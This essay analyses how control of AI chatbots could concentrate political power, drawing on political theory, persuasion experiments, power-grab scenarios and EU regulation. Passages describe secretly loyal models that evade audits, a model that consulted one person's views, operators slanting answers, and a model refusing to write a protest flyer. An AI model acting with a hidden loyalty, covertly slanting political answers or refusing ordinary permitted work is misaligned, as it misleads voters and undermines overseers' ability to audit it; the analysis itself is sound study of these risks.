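A political columnist gains readers because they find her views on politics worth reading, whereas an AI company gains users because its chatbot is good at fixing spreadsheets and planning holidays, regardless of the merit of its owner's views on tax. If the company used the chatbot to promote those views, it would be like a supermarket putting a political leaflet in every shopping bag. Berlusconi's channels also won their audience for reasons largely unrelated to the merit of his political views.

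How much each citizen can demand is less clear. Cohen and Fung hold that a fair opportunity to speak "is not a right to have others listen". Lazar thinks people have some claim to an audience, which they can lose by what they say. Suppose a chatbot explains a housing bill to thousands of people and never mentions the tenants' case against it. If Lazar is right, this may wrong the tenants even though nobody has stopped them from speaking. On Cohen and Fung's view, the tenants have a weaker complaint, but the chatbot's users could still object that they didn't hear diverse views.

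The second premise is the weak one for now, because few people rely on chatbots for news. It would be much stronger if people got most of their political information from one or two personal agents.

### Power that nobody has used

Baker's argument is about how much influence people have compared with one another, whereas the philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with whether one person is at another's mercy. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit starts from Isaiah Berlin's image of a free choice as a set of open doors and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close one of them at will. Someone who walks through an open door because the doorkeeper happens to allow it is still under the doorkeeper's control.

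A doorkeeper need not block an option completely. Pettit also counts deceiving people about an option, or manipulating how they understand it, as a way of hindering their choice. This makes his theory relevant to a system that supplies information:

1. People are free in a choice only if nobody else can hinder their options at will.
2. Misleading people about an option hinders it.
3. The operator of an AI system can mislead people who rely on it about the options in a vote.
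4. Therefore, those people are not free in that choice, even if the operator has never misled anyone.

Suppose a woman relies only on her chatbot to learn about local ballot measures, and its answers have always been honest. Someone at the company could still change its answer about next year's school tax, and she would probably vote differently without knowing why. On Pettit's view, the company's power to do this makes her unfree even if the company never uses it.

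#### Can users protect themselves by leaving?

A voter could also consult another chatbot or read the local paper, and one who regularly compares several independent sources is hardly under any one operator's control. The experiments on stealth persuasion and the erratic effects of xAI's edits to Grok also suggest that operators can't mislead people as reliably as a gatekeeper can block access. The third premise therefore applies mainly to people who rely heavily on one system.

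Defenders of technology companies often argue that users consent to a company's power by choosing its product. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* offers three replies, which Lazar developed for social platforms. People who leave a popular network lose access to everyone still on it. Platforms also affect people who never joined. And even if everyone had joined willingly, their individual choices would not be a collective decision about how public debate should work.

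The first reply is weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot remains useful even if none of its user's friends have it, but the second is stronger. If 60% of a town's voters rely on a chatbot that misleads them about the school tax, the other 40% must live with the result, even if they cancelled their accounts years ago. The option to leave therefore does little to protect an electorate, although it protects individual users fairly well if they notice a problem.

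#### Lazar's different route

Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, is also suspicious of power that its holder may never abuse, but he does not share Pettit's ideal. He thinks nobody could remove every possibility of interference, and trying to would be undesirable. For instance, a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on one household, and if this possibility alone makes people unfree, everyone is always unfree.

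Lazar starts instead from individual freedom, equality and collective self-government. Power over others exposes them to a risk of wrongful interference, places the powerful above them, and prevents the group from governing itself. These are reasons to be suspicious of power, but not always to abolish it. Those who hold power can justify it if they pursue the right ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to exercise it. Lazar can therefore count strict rules and a low risk of abuse in an operator's favour, while Pettit would not count the low risk if the operator could still interfere at will.

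Lazar also explains that this power is unusual because the operator of an AI system can act on millions of people and adapt to each of them. Laws and languages affect what millions of people can do or say, but no single person can rewrite them overnight. A go-between such as Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* can adapt his manipulation to each victim, but he has time for only a few.

Lazar argues that what companies call aligning a model with human values is largely a way of exercising power over its users, because it limits what they can do with it. Few people would object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but post-training can also make a model refuse to write a protest flyer, as happened in the Oversight Board's tests.

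It may be hard to find someone who can answer for a particular refusal. Anthropic's first list of principles for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. Some principles overlapped or conflicted, and the list did not rank them. Lazar concludes that the model did much of the interpreting and so exercised some power itself, though he doesn't mean that it was morally responsible. An operator could truthfully say that nobody had decided to refuse a certain request.

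### Persuasion that bypasses reasons

Deliberation is supposed to improve decisions because people change their minds for good reasons. Hewitt and colleagues describe a worry that AI could undermine people's ability to form their own views by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. As an argument about legitimacy, it has these steps:

1. Public discussion makes laws more legitimate only if people change their minds in response to reasons they can assess.
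2. AI systems can change people's minds without giving them such reasons.
3. An operator can use this ability on a large part of the electorate.
4. Therefore, laws that result from such persuasion lack the legitimacy that discussion would have given them.

The experiments by Hackenburg et al. provide a strong objection to the second premise. Their AI systems persuaded people by supplying dozens of relevant claims, much as a well-prepared speaker would. If a man drops his opposition to a nuclear power station after learning how it would store its waste, he has done what deliberative democrats ask of citizens, and his source's extensive knowledge seems a poor reason to object.

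The same experiments also support the premise, however, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A listener who can't tell them apart is responding to what looks like a reason. People are also bad at spotting a human speaker's false claims, but in a good debate an opponent has an incentive to point them out, whereas a conversation with a persuasive chatbot includes no opponent.

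#### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

An ordinary chatbot might do better because it isn't instructed to win. DeliberationBench, which Hewitt and colleagues published in March 2026, tests this indirectly through a comparison with deliberative polls. They chose the polls as their standard because people can accept their process as fair without first agreeing on which opinions are correct.

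The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. The four polls took place between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 American participants. Their proposals included ones on clean energy, ranked-choice voting and a grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. Half of the 12 topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave.

For the new experiment, Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The discussions lasted 10 minutes on average, and participants sent between two and ten messages. They rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion.

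Participants' ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points, up or down, on the US policy questions and by 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Some of this movement is probably inconsistency, since people seldom give exactly the same rating twice. The match with the polls matters more. If there were no real relationship, a match at least this close would occur about 2% of the time for the US policy questions and 1% for the chatbot questions. For people who had discussed travel, the figures were 46% and 26%.

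The chatbots did not reproduce everything that happened in the polls:

| Change during the discussion, in points on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions on US policy (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread did not clearly differ from the change in the travel group, and the change in the partisan gap could easily be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with their users more than a political opponent would, but did not test this.

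These results count against the claim that ordinary chatbots usually bypass people's reasoning. If a chatbot mainly flattered or confused people, we would have little reason to expect their opinions to move in the same direction as those of citizens who had read balanced briefings and questioned experts. But this evidence is indirect, because people can reach the same conclusion in different ways. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers not to train models to score well on the test.

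A comparison across 65 proposals is also a poor way to detect a company slanting its model's answers on just one, such as a tax proposal, because the overall match with the polls would hardly change. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one and consider those that would benefit the model's maker especially worrying. Some of their questions could reveal such a conflict of interest, including one about whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. Every company in the experiment has a stake in that issue.

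The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of quality. This suggests that none of the companies had an unusual influence on these subjects. It also suggests that people can't judge how much a chatbot affects their views by how much they like it, and that switching to another might not change the effect much.

The polls are also an imperfect standard. Experts chose what went into the briefings, and Hewitt and colleagues left out subjects such as immigration because the facts had changed since the polls. A chatbot with newer information might rightly move people in the opposite direction from the polls.

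### Answers that nobody else sees

Even a chatbot that gives good reasons usually gives them to one person at a time. The argument from lost publicity concerns what happens to everyone else:

1. Public debate corrects bad arguments only if people who could answer them know that others have heard them.
2. An AI system's answers are private and can differ from user to user.
3. Therefore, people who could answer a bad argument often won't know that the system has made it.
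4. Therefore, public debate becomes worse at correcting mistakes as more political argument moves into these conversations.

Suppose a council is considering closing a library, and a chatbot tells 5,000 residents that hardly anyone uses it, based on a figure from a year when the building was closed for repairs. If the local paper had printed this, the librarian would have written in to correct it. Because the chatbot says it in private conversations, she doesn't know about the claim and can't correct it.

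The loss affects collective action as well as the correction of errors. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* stresses the value of many people looking at the same thing and knowing that others are looking too, because this is how they discover who else might act with them. Suppose 300 tenants of the same landlord each ask a chatbot about mould in their flats. They may all get excellent advice, but none will learn that the others have the same problem. If they had complained on a neighbourhood forum instead, they might have found each other and formed a tenants' association.

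Lazar follows Habermas in arguing that people need protected private communication to work out ideas before they defend them in public. A chatbot conversation, however, is often hidden from other citizens but not from the chatbot's operator. The operator may be able to see that 300 people have asked about the same building, while the tenants cannot.

#### People still talk to one another

Chatbot users also talk to their families, colleagues and neighbours. One of the 5,000 residents may repeat the claim at work, where a colleague who uses the library every week will correct it. Chatbots may encourage such conversations by helping people understand an issue well enough to discuss it. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but they think the models could strengthen informal public debate.

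This reply is strong as long as people use chatbots alongside other sources. But colleagues can correct only the person who repeats the claim. She may not mention that it came from a chatbot, and the chatbot will go on giving everyone else the same answer. When a newspaper prints a correction, other readers can see it too.

Privacy can also make defeat harder to accept. Lazar and Manuali argue that transparent procedures give losers a reason to accept the result, because they can see how they lost. An opaque model that combines citizens' views into a single statement gives them no such reason, since they can't repeat the calculation or rule out interference. Something similar could happen after an ordinary referendum. The losing side can recount the votes and read the newspapers that supported the winners, but it can't read what a chatbot told millions of voters. People might suspect manipulation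 even if there was none, and an honest operator would struggle to prove them wrong.

Researchers can restore some of the lost publicity by asking chatbots standard questions and publishing the answers. Such an audit might have revealed the mistake about the library, but it would not have helped the tenants meet one another.

### Is deliberation the right standard?

Some political scientists think this discussion starts from the wrong picture of democracy. In their view, people usually enter politics by joining a union, a church group or a party, and they learn what they want by working with its other members. Few enter politics to weigh arguments impartially. These groups compete, but they expect to deal with each other again, so they have a reason to compromise and accept defeat. A randomly chosen assembly may reason well for a weekend, but it cannot mobilise members or trade future favours.

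One example of what these critics have in mind is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers and child-care providers. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim groups and some of its rural members supported the ruling. Doran Schrantz, then its executive director, brought their leaders together to decide whether the coalition could survive. They had practised negotiating with one another for years, and they stayed together without settling the question of abortion. In 2023 they helped to pass one of the strongest packages of social legislation in the country.

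Deliberative democrats can reply that the leaders were deliberating, at least about their common aims. But the critics are right that the leaders' main achievement was not persuasion, and that a test such as DeliberationBench would miss that achievement. A chatbot could bring every citizen's opinions closer to the informed average without helping any of them build a coalition.

In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar takes a position between the two sides. He wants people to be able to find one another, hold the powerful to account and prepare to act together. He rejects Cohen and Fung's norm of arguing in terms of the common good, because privileged people may be better at presenting their interests that way. He asks only that citizens tolerate one another and trust one another enough to abide by a shared procedure.

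The argument about bypassing reasons would matter less to the critics of deliberation, since they never expected politics to consist mainly of reasoning. But they would have at least as much cause to worry about concentrated control. Lasting groups depend on leaders learning what their members want, and members learning what the group can achieve. Suppose a union asks 20,000 nurses about a pay offer and uses an AI system to summarise their replies. If the summary understates the anger of night-shift staff, the leaders may accept an offer that splits the union. Whoever controls the system could cause this split without changing any nurse's mind.

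AI could also make groups seem unnecessary. A campaign that sends every voter a different message may win an election without its supporters meeting or learning that they want incompatible things. Such a coalition has had no practice at compromise and may break up at the first dispute. And if one party's allies control the system that most voters consult, its rivals may doubt that they will ever have a fair chance of winning, which would give them less reason to accept defeat.

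### A monopoly that never abuses its power

Imagine a country in which everyone uses the same AI system for information about public affairs. The system is accurate and even-handed, and its operator has never used it to favour anyone and never will. Lazar considers a similar case, in which an AI system governs all public communication well. He thinks governing well would still leave open the question of what gave the system the right to rule.

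| Argument | Does it apply to this monopoly? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal opportunity | Partly | The operator does not promote its own views, but still decides what counts as even-handed |
| Domination | Yes for Pettit, partly for Lazar | The operator could mislead people at will, though it never does |
| Bypassing reasons | Hardly | People receive accurate reasons on all sides |
| Lost publicity | It depends on the design | Private answers keep people apart, but the operator could publish them in a form that protects users |

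Being even-handed requires difficult decisions about which views to present. In a dispute over a carbon tax, an economist, a steelworker, a climate activist and a libertarian may hold four different positions. A system that presents two sides must choose which two, and one that presents all four must decide that no other position is worth including. Reasonable people would make these choices differently. If there were several systems, users could at least notice the differences. With a single system, one company's idea of fairness becomes the standard for the whole country, even if the company sincerely tries to be fair.

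For Pettit the case is straightforward, because a well-meaning operator still has the power to interfere. Lazar's account gives a more mixed result. If the operator will never abuse its power, there is no risk of wrongful interference, but only the inventor of the example can know that. The citizens know only that they have seen no abuse so far, which would also be true the day before the first one. Even without abuse, they live under an arrangement that they didn't choose together and that places one company above them.

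The argument about bypassing reasons largely fails here, because relying on a source with an excellent record is not irrational. People who had trusted the system for years would probably believe it if it made a mistake, but most people trust a good doctor in the same way.

A supporter of the monopoly could argue that these citizens might be better informed than any electorate in history. If the purpose of democracy is to make good decisions, they may be better off than people who choose between several slanted newspapers. I don't think the argument from domination is enough to refute this, because many people would accept a little domination in return for far fewer false beliefs.

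Mansbridge's concern about systems that lose the ability to correct themselves seems to me a better answer. Suppose the monopoly's system is right about 99 public questions out of 100. Fewer people would then pay for newspapers or independent research, which cost more. After a generation, few reporters might still have the skills to find the one wrong answer and show that it was wrong. The operator would have done nothing dishonest and might be as unaware of the mistake as everyone else.

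The citizens might also disagree with the operator's idea of fairness. If they could vote to change the rules or replace the operator, most of the objection about authority would disappear, although the government that carried out their decision might become the doorkeeper. Before voting, they would need to know how well the system had performed and what the alternatives were, but their only source on both would be the system itself.

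## Could control of AI communication help a small group take or keep political power?

Control of AI communication could help a small group keep political power, but probably wouldn't be enough to take it. Governments dismantling democracies have often silenced the press, and coup plotters are more likely to succeed if they can convince others that they have already won. The idea that a chatbot could serve the same purposes is still mostly conjecture.

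### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from January 2026, that AI companies could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base". He admits in the same passage, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes, that the warning is awkward coming from someone in his position.

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* represents powerful AI as 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. The third of the five risks it lists, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is that someone powerful uses such AI to seize power. Amodei ranks the groups he worries about, starting with the most worrying: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large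 data centres, and AI companies. Companies come last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or look suspicious.

Amodei's argument that AI could be used to brainwash people starts from users who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while talking to chatbots. If today's models can affect people this strongly, he reasons, much more capable models with years of information about their users could probably convert many or most people to any ideology. The cases are real, but they involve a minority of users, and nobody chose what those users would come to believe. To brainwash a population, an operator would have to influence most people and control what they came to believe. In the experiment by Velez and his co-authors, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved a hypothetical vote by about one point.

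Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The accusation is a reason to check Amodei's claims, although this one also invites scrutiny of his own company. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points to the East India Company and the corporations of America's Gilded Age, which grew powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one. These precedents have little to do with what people read, since the company drew power from its army and the corporations from their money.

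### How 80,000 Hours expects power to concentrate

*Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote in 2025 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is one of the few overviews of the wider risk. Hadshar begins by arguing that large undertakings have always needed many people, and somebody had to convince them that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A group that could automate such work with AI systems would not have to convince anyone.

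She describes three ways this could concentrate political power. In a power grab, a small group uses AI to take over an institution, for instance through military systems that obey one official instead of the law. Economic forces could make AI companies so rich that a government depends on them for taxes and has less reason to look after its voters. In epistemic interference, most people become less able to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interests.

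Each of these would make the others easier. A group that seized a leading company would control more wealth and information. Wealth buys political influence, which could help the group prepare a power grab. People who don't understand what is happening are less likely to stop the company's seizure or the power grab.

Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which in 2029 builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Afraid of losing to China, the American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask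 their personal AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest, usually from a model that one of the two companies built. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

Conversational AI plays a part only late in this scenario. Apex gets its power from its technical lead, its council seats and its tax payments, and the AI advisers help to keep the public from objecting. Operators can already slant their systems' answers, so there is evidence for that part of the scenario. It is conjecture that one company will gain such a lead, that AI companies will pay most of the taxes, and that biased advice will quieten opposition to a merger.

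### What epistemic interference would involve

The profile suggests four causes of epistemic interference. Secrecy and speed could prevent people from following events even if nobody tried to persuade them.

| Cause | How it could help a small group | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can't oppose plans they don't know about | Companies already use some models that they haven't released, which doesn't show that anyone is hiding a bid for power |
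| Speed of AI progress | Only people with the best AI can keep up with events | Conjecture |
| Biased AI advisers | People who rely on AI to understand events get advice that favours the company behind it | xAI's edits changed Grok's political answers, but the effect of such a bias on opposition to a company is untested |
| Persuasion campaigns | Each legislator faces a lobbying effort designed for that person, perhaps with an offer of help at the next election | AI out-argues professionals in conversations with the public, but legislators may be harder to move |

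In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her article, Hadshar reports finding "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference could happen in practice, how much it would matter or how to stop it. She still thinks it might be very important, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest. The article is more cautious, and says that epistemic interference alone probably won't lead to extreme concentration of power.

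A company's AI could favour the company without any order from its managers if nobody considered how training might bias it. If a parliament were debating whether to break up the company, the company's chatbot might mention the threat to jobs in most answers and the company's market share in few, and every statement could be true.

The little evidence available is mildly reassuring. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in deliberative polls even when the subject was how chatbots should behave, although none of the companies was facing a vote on its own future.

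### Silencing the press when democracies decline

*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short note that deliberately argues one side, makes a historical argument for taking epistemic interference seriously. It argues that control of information has played a significant role in coups and in backsliding (the gradual weakening of a democracy, often by its own elected leaders), so it will probably matter with AI too.

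Much of the research on democratic backsliding examines which parts of a democracy fail first. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (2022), Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues examined all 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy declined substantially. In 62 of them, the democracy broke down. The researchers used 31 indicators of how well three groups held the government to account: parliaments, courts and other state bodies; the media and civil society; and voters. They compared the indicators in pairs. For example, if press freedom scored higher than judicial independence through most of an episode's stages, they inferred that the courts had weakened first.

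Sato and colleagues found that checks by parliaments, courts and other state bodies usually weakened first, then the media and civil society, and finally elections. They had expected the media and civil society to decline first. The media and civil society declined earlier in countries with long experience of democracy than in newer democracies, which fits the researchers' prediction that leaders who face well-established courts and parliaments will start with easier targets.

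Other researchers place attacks on the press earlier in the move towards autocracy. In the eight countries that moved furthest towards autocracy between 2010 and 2020, governments typically repressed the media, universities and civil society before they tampered with formal institutions such as elections, according to a comparison by Hellmeier and others cited by Sato and colleagues. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which measures democracy around the world, calls free speech rights "often the first 'domino' to fall", KTVZ reports. Its *Democracy Report 2026* found that freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries in 2025. Governments now censor the media in 32 of the 44 countries that are moving towards autocracy, according to Democracy Without Borders.

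These findings suggest that a leader who is dismantling a democracy will probably restrict the press before elections become meaningless. They don't show that the leader would have failed without those restrictions. A government may censor newspapers because it has already defeated the courts, in which case censorship is partly a result of its power. Sato and colleagues describe a sequence and acknowledge that unobserved factors may partly drive it.

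The governments in these studies were also already in office and could close a newspaper or prosecute its editor. An AI company has no such powers, and its users can still read what its critics publish. The evidence therefore applies best to a government with leverage over AI companies. A leader who already controlled the newspapers would have good reason to want control of chatbots too, because otherwise people could ask them about what the newspapers had left out.

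Berlusconi is a closer precedent for an owner who seeks office himself. His control of television gained him several percentage points of the vote, but he still lost the elections of 1996 and 2006.

Public understanding also matters more to some would-be autocrats than to others. The note draws on work by Riedl and others that distinguishes four routes to autocracy. A strong party can use its majority in the legislature, as in Hungary and Turkey, or a populist president can appeal directly to voters, as in Venezuela. Both need public support, which a slanted AI system might help supply. Elsewhere a powerful executive has simply acted while its opponents were weak, as in Tunisia, or elites have colluded, as in Guatemala. A well-informed public would have more trouble stopping the last two.

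### Coups and what people expect of others

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* examines why about half of all coups fail, using data he compiled on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. War on the Rocks explains that Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which people try to end up on the winning side, rather than as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a violent election, in which soldiers support the side they prefer. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding and face great danger if they choose wrongly.

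Suppose ten commanders control a capital, and a coup needs six of them. Each will do what they expect the others to do, so the coup fails if they all expect resistance and succeeds if they all expect the others to join, even if none of them likes the plotters. A broadcast announcing that the government has fallen could convince them that the others will join, without changing anyone's political opinions.

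This helps explain how very small forces have taken over whole countries. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. It also notes that mature democracies almost never have coups.

Singh's findings depend on communication within the security forces, so they are weak evidence about chatbots and the general public. Few officers would use a consumer chatbot to find out whether their government had fallen. The findings would apply more directly if an army used AI to summarise reports from its units, because whoever controlled that system could mislead every commander at once. This scenario is conjecture, and it concerns military software more than public discourse.

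The idea of a coordination game may be more useful than the coups because it also applies to strikes and protests, which people are more willing to join if they expect others to come. An operator could discourage people from joining by having its chatbot understate how many others share their complaint, without criticizing the complaint. The stealth persuasion experiment measured what people thought of a policy, so we can't infer from its small effect how easily a chatbot could change what people believe about one another.

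### Hidden loyalties

An operator who planned to use a chatbot at a critical moment would want to keep the plan secret. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Even the developer may not know about the loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who tampers with the training data.

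Secret loyalties can differ in how often they affect a model's behaviour and how much they leave to its judgement. Suppose someone makes a widely used model loyal to a president. If it praised him whenever his name came up, testers would soon notice. But it might answer every question fairly for years and then, after a disputed election, tell people that a court ruling against him was only advisory. Tests before the election could easily miss this. Other companies' products built on the same model might give the same answer, so a user who compared two of them could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

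The example also shows that such a loyalty is hard to find if it affects only a few answers, but then it can't do much in ordinary times. Auditors have more chances to find one that affects answers on thousands of subjects. A narrow loyalty is therefore more useful for protecting someone in a crisis than for slowly changing a country's politics.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) says that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these escape audits in which the testers see only the model's answers. The paper also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts, but users could see those searches, and they would count as a secret loyalty only if someone had intended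 them.

Hadshar suggests in her profile that secretly loyal models could help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, until loyal systems were running in governments and armies. This remains conjecture. She notes that detection methods will also improve, but that outside auditors may not get enough access to use them.

### Would public opinion matter?

Someone with enough force or money may not need the public's agreement. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers how the leader of an AI project, a head of state or a military official might seize power. It focuses on AI that surpasses top experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and discusses public opinion much less.

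This objection is right in the extreme case. If machines did nearly all the work and the fighting, strikes and mutinies would achieve nothing and rulers could ignore what people thought, so an operator's control over public information would hardly matter. But a company seeking that position would first have to get past regulators, courts and elected governments, all of which respond to public opinion to some extent. Biased AI advice would be most useful to it during that period. In Hadshar's scenario, the time to stop Apex is when the president tries to block the merger, and by 2035 it hardly matters what citizens hear.

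Power may also stay distributed. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI's persuasive abilities might stay limited and that automated research might not give any developer a lasting lead. Most powerful people today would lose if one small group took control, so they have good reason to resist. Competition is an especially good defence in communication because people can immediately check a slanted answer by asking a rival's chatbot, whereas a country with the second-best weapons may have no such remedy.

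According to *New 80k problem profile*, some people who worry about deliberate attempts to seize power mainly fear the head of an AI company, while others mainly fear a head of state. In the case of public information, the head of state is the more plausible danger for now, because a government can combine pressure on AI companies with control of the police and the courts. The head of a company would have to mislead users for years without employees, rivals or officials exposing the deception, and covert persuasion has so far had only small effects. An alliance between the two would be harder to stop than either alone, because the government would no longer have a reason to investigate the company.

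## What could limit the power of those who control these systems?

From January 2027, EU law will require ChatGPT's operator to assess how the chatbot's web searches could affect elections and public debate. Neither that law nor any company's own rules would reliably stop an owner from quietly slanting a chatbot's conversations. Proposals that go further, such as personal agents controlled only by their users, are mostly untested.

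### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI's deadline to comply is January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

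The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". An answer in full sentences can therefore count as a search result. Pinsent Masons and another law firm, Slaughter and May, describe what OpenAI will have to do:

| Duty | What OpenAI must do | What this could reveal about a slant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Look for systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them | Effects that OpenAI itself thinks to look for |
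| Mitigation | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks | Whether OpenAI acted on what it found |
| Audit | Submit to an independent audit every year | Gaps between its stated measures and its practice |
| Data access | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Patterns that no single user could see |

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for researchers to get data. Those with official approval can request internal data to study systemic risks. Others, including researchers at non-profit organisations, are entitled only to data already publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This second route is less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because hardly any of a chatbot's conversations are public. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using approved access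 to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

Media pluralism means that people can find a variety of independent news sources, and the DSA protects it as part of freedom of expression. The law also counts negative effects on civic discourse and elections as systemic risks. It does not define civic discourse, but the term presumably means much the same as public discourse.

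Suppose ChatGPT starts relying on two national newspapers to answer questions about a regional election and stops citing local ones. Voters may hear less about a hospital closure that only local papers covered, which would affect civic discourse. The local papers may also lose readers and income, which would affect media pluralism. OpenAI would have to consider both effects even if every answer were accurate.

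#### Where search ends and conversation begins

ChatGPT does not search the web for every answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the 159.1 million monthly users OpenAI reports in the EU are only those who use its search function. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* draws on Politico's reporting to show how the designation might cover only part of a conversation. An answer about which candidates are standing in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a follow-up discussion of whom to vote for may not.

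The Commission could have classed ChatGPT as an online platform, like Reddit, but platforms have a legal protection called safe harbour, which generally means they are not liable for what their users post. OpenAI might have argued that ChatGPT's answers were also other people's content, although its own model writes them. The Commission avoided that problem by classing ChatGPT as a search engine, but this left it unclear how the DSA applies to ordinary conversation. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine".

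Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around this difficulty. OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and the chat function may be one of those systems. The European Commission likewise expects to gain powers to investigate "any related system". In early September it had not yet published its full decision, so it was unclear how far it would go.

A narrow reading that covered only ChatGPT's searches would leave out long conversations about a single subject, where experiments have found the largest persuasive effects. Regulators might still learn something about those conversations from the searches, because the same post-training affects both.

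#### Slow investigations and political pressure

DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), while the edit that made Grok bring up South Africa lasted several hours. A regulator would therefore seldom catch a slant before the election it was meant to influence. Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue may deter a company that wants to make money in Europe, but an owner who cared more about the election might decide to pay.

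Critics also worry that the rules protect established companies, because only they can afford to comply. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs a large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. The 45-million threshold addresses much of this objection, since a new chatbot has time to grow before the duties apply.

Politics is harder to keep out of enforcement because the Commission is itself a political body. The American government has imposed visa bans on people involved in EU technology regulation, and it could press the Commission to go easy on an American chatbot. The Commission could also be tempted to press for friendlier answers about itself. The DSA reduces this second danger somewhat by letting the company choose its own measures, which gives officials less say over particular answers. Verfassungsblog suggests that the EU consider independent oversight.

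### The AI Act's rules on manipulation and disclosure

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 applies when a system meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
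4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that secretly argued against basic income in conversations about household budgets might meet the first condition. The second would be hard to establish if its arguments were accurate. The third would be hard to prove for any particular voter, since the average effect on a hypothetical vote was only about one percentage point. The fourth might require officials to treat support for one side of a lawful debate as harmful. The ban suits a chatbot that tricks people out of their savings much better.

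The act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings extra duties such as human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A general chatbot will probably stay outside this category because its maker doesn't offer it as a tool for influencing votes, and an owner who did intend to use it that way would have a strong incentive to hide it.

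Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Next Web reports that experts advising on these rules singled out large-scale manipulation, weapons, hacking and loss of control. The duty applies to the model itself, so it could in principle cover post-training. But Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thinks the guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights.

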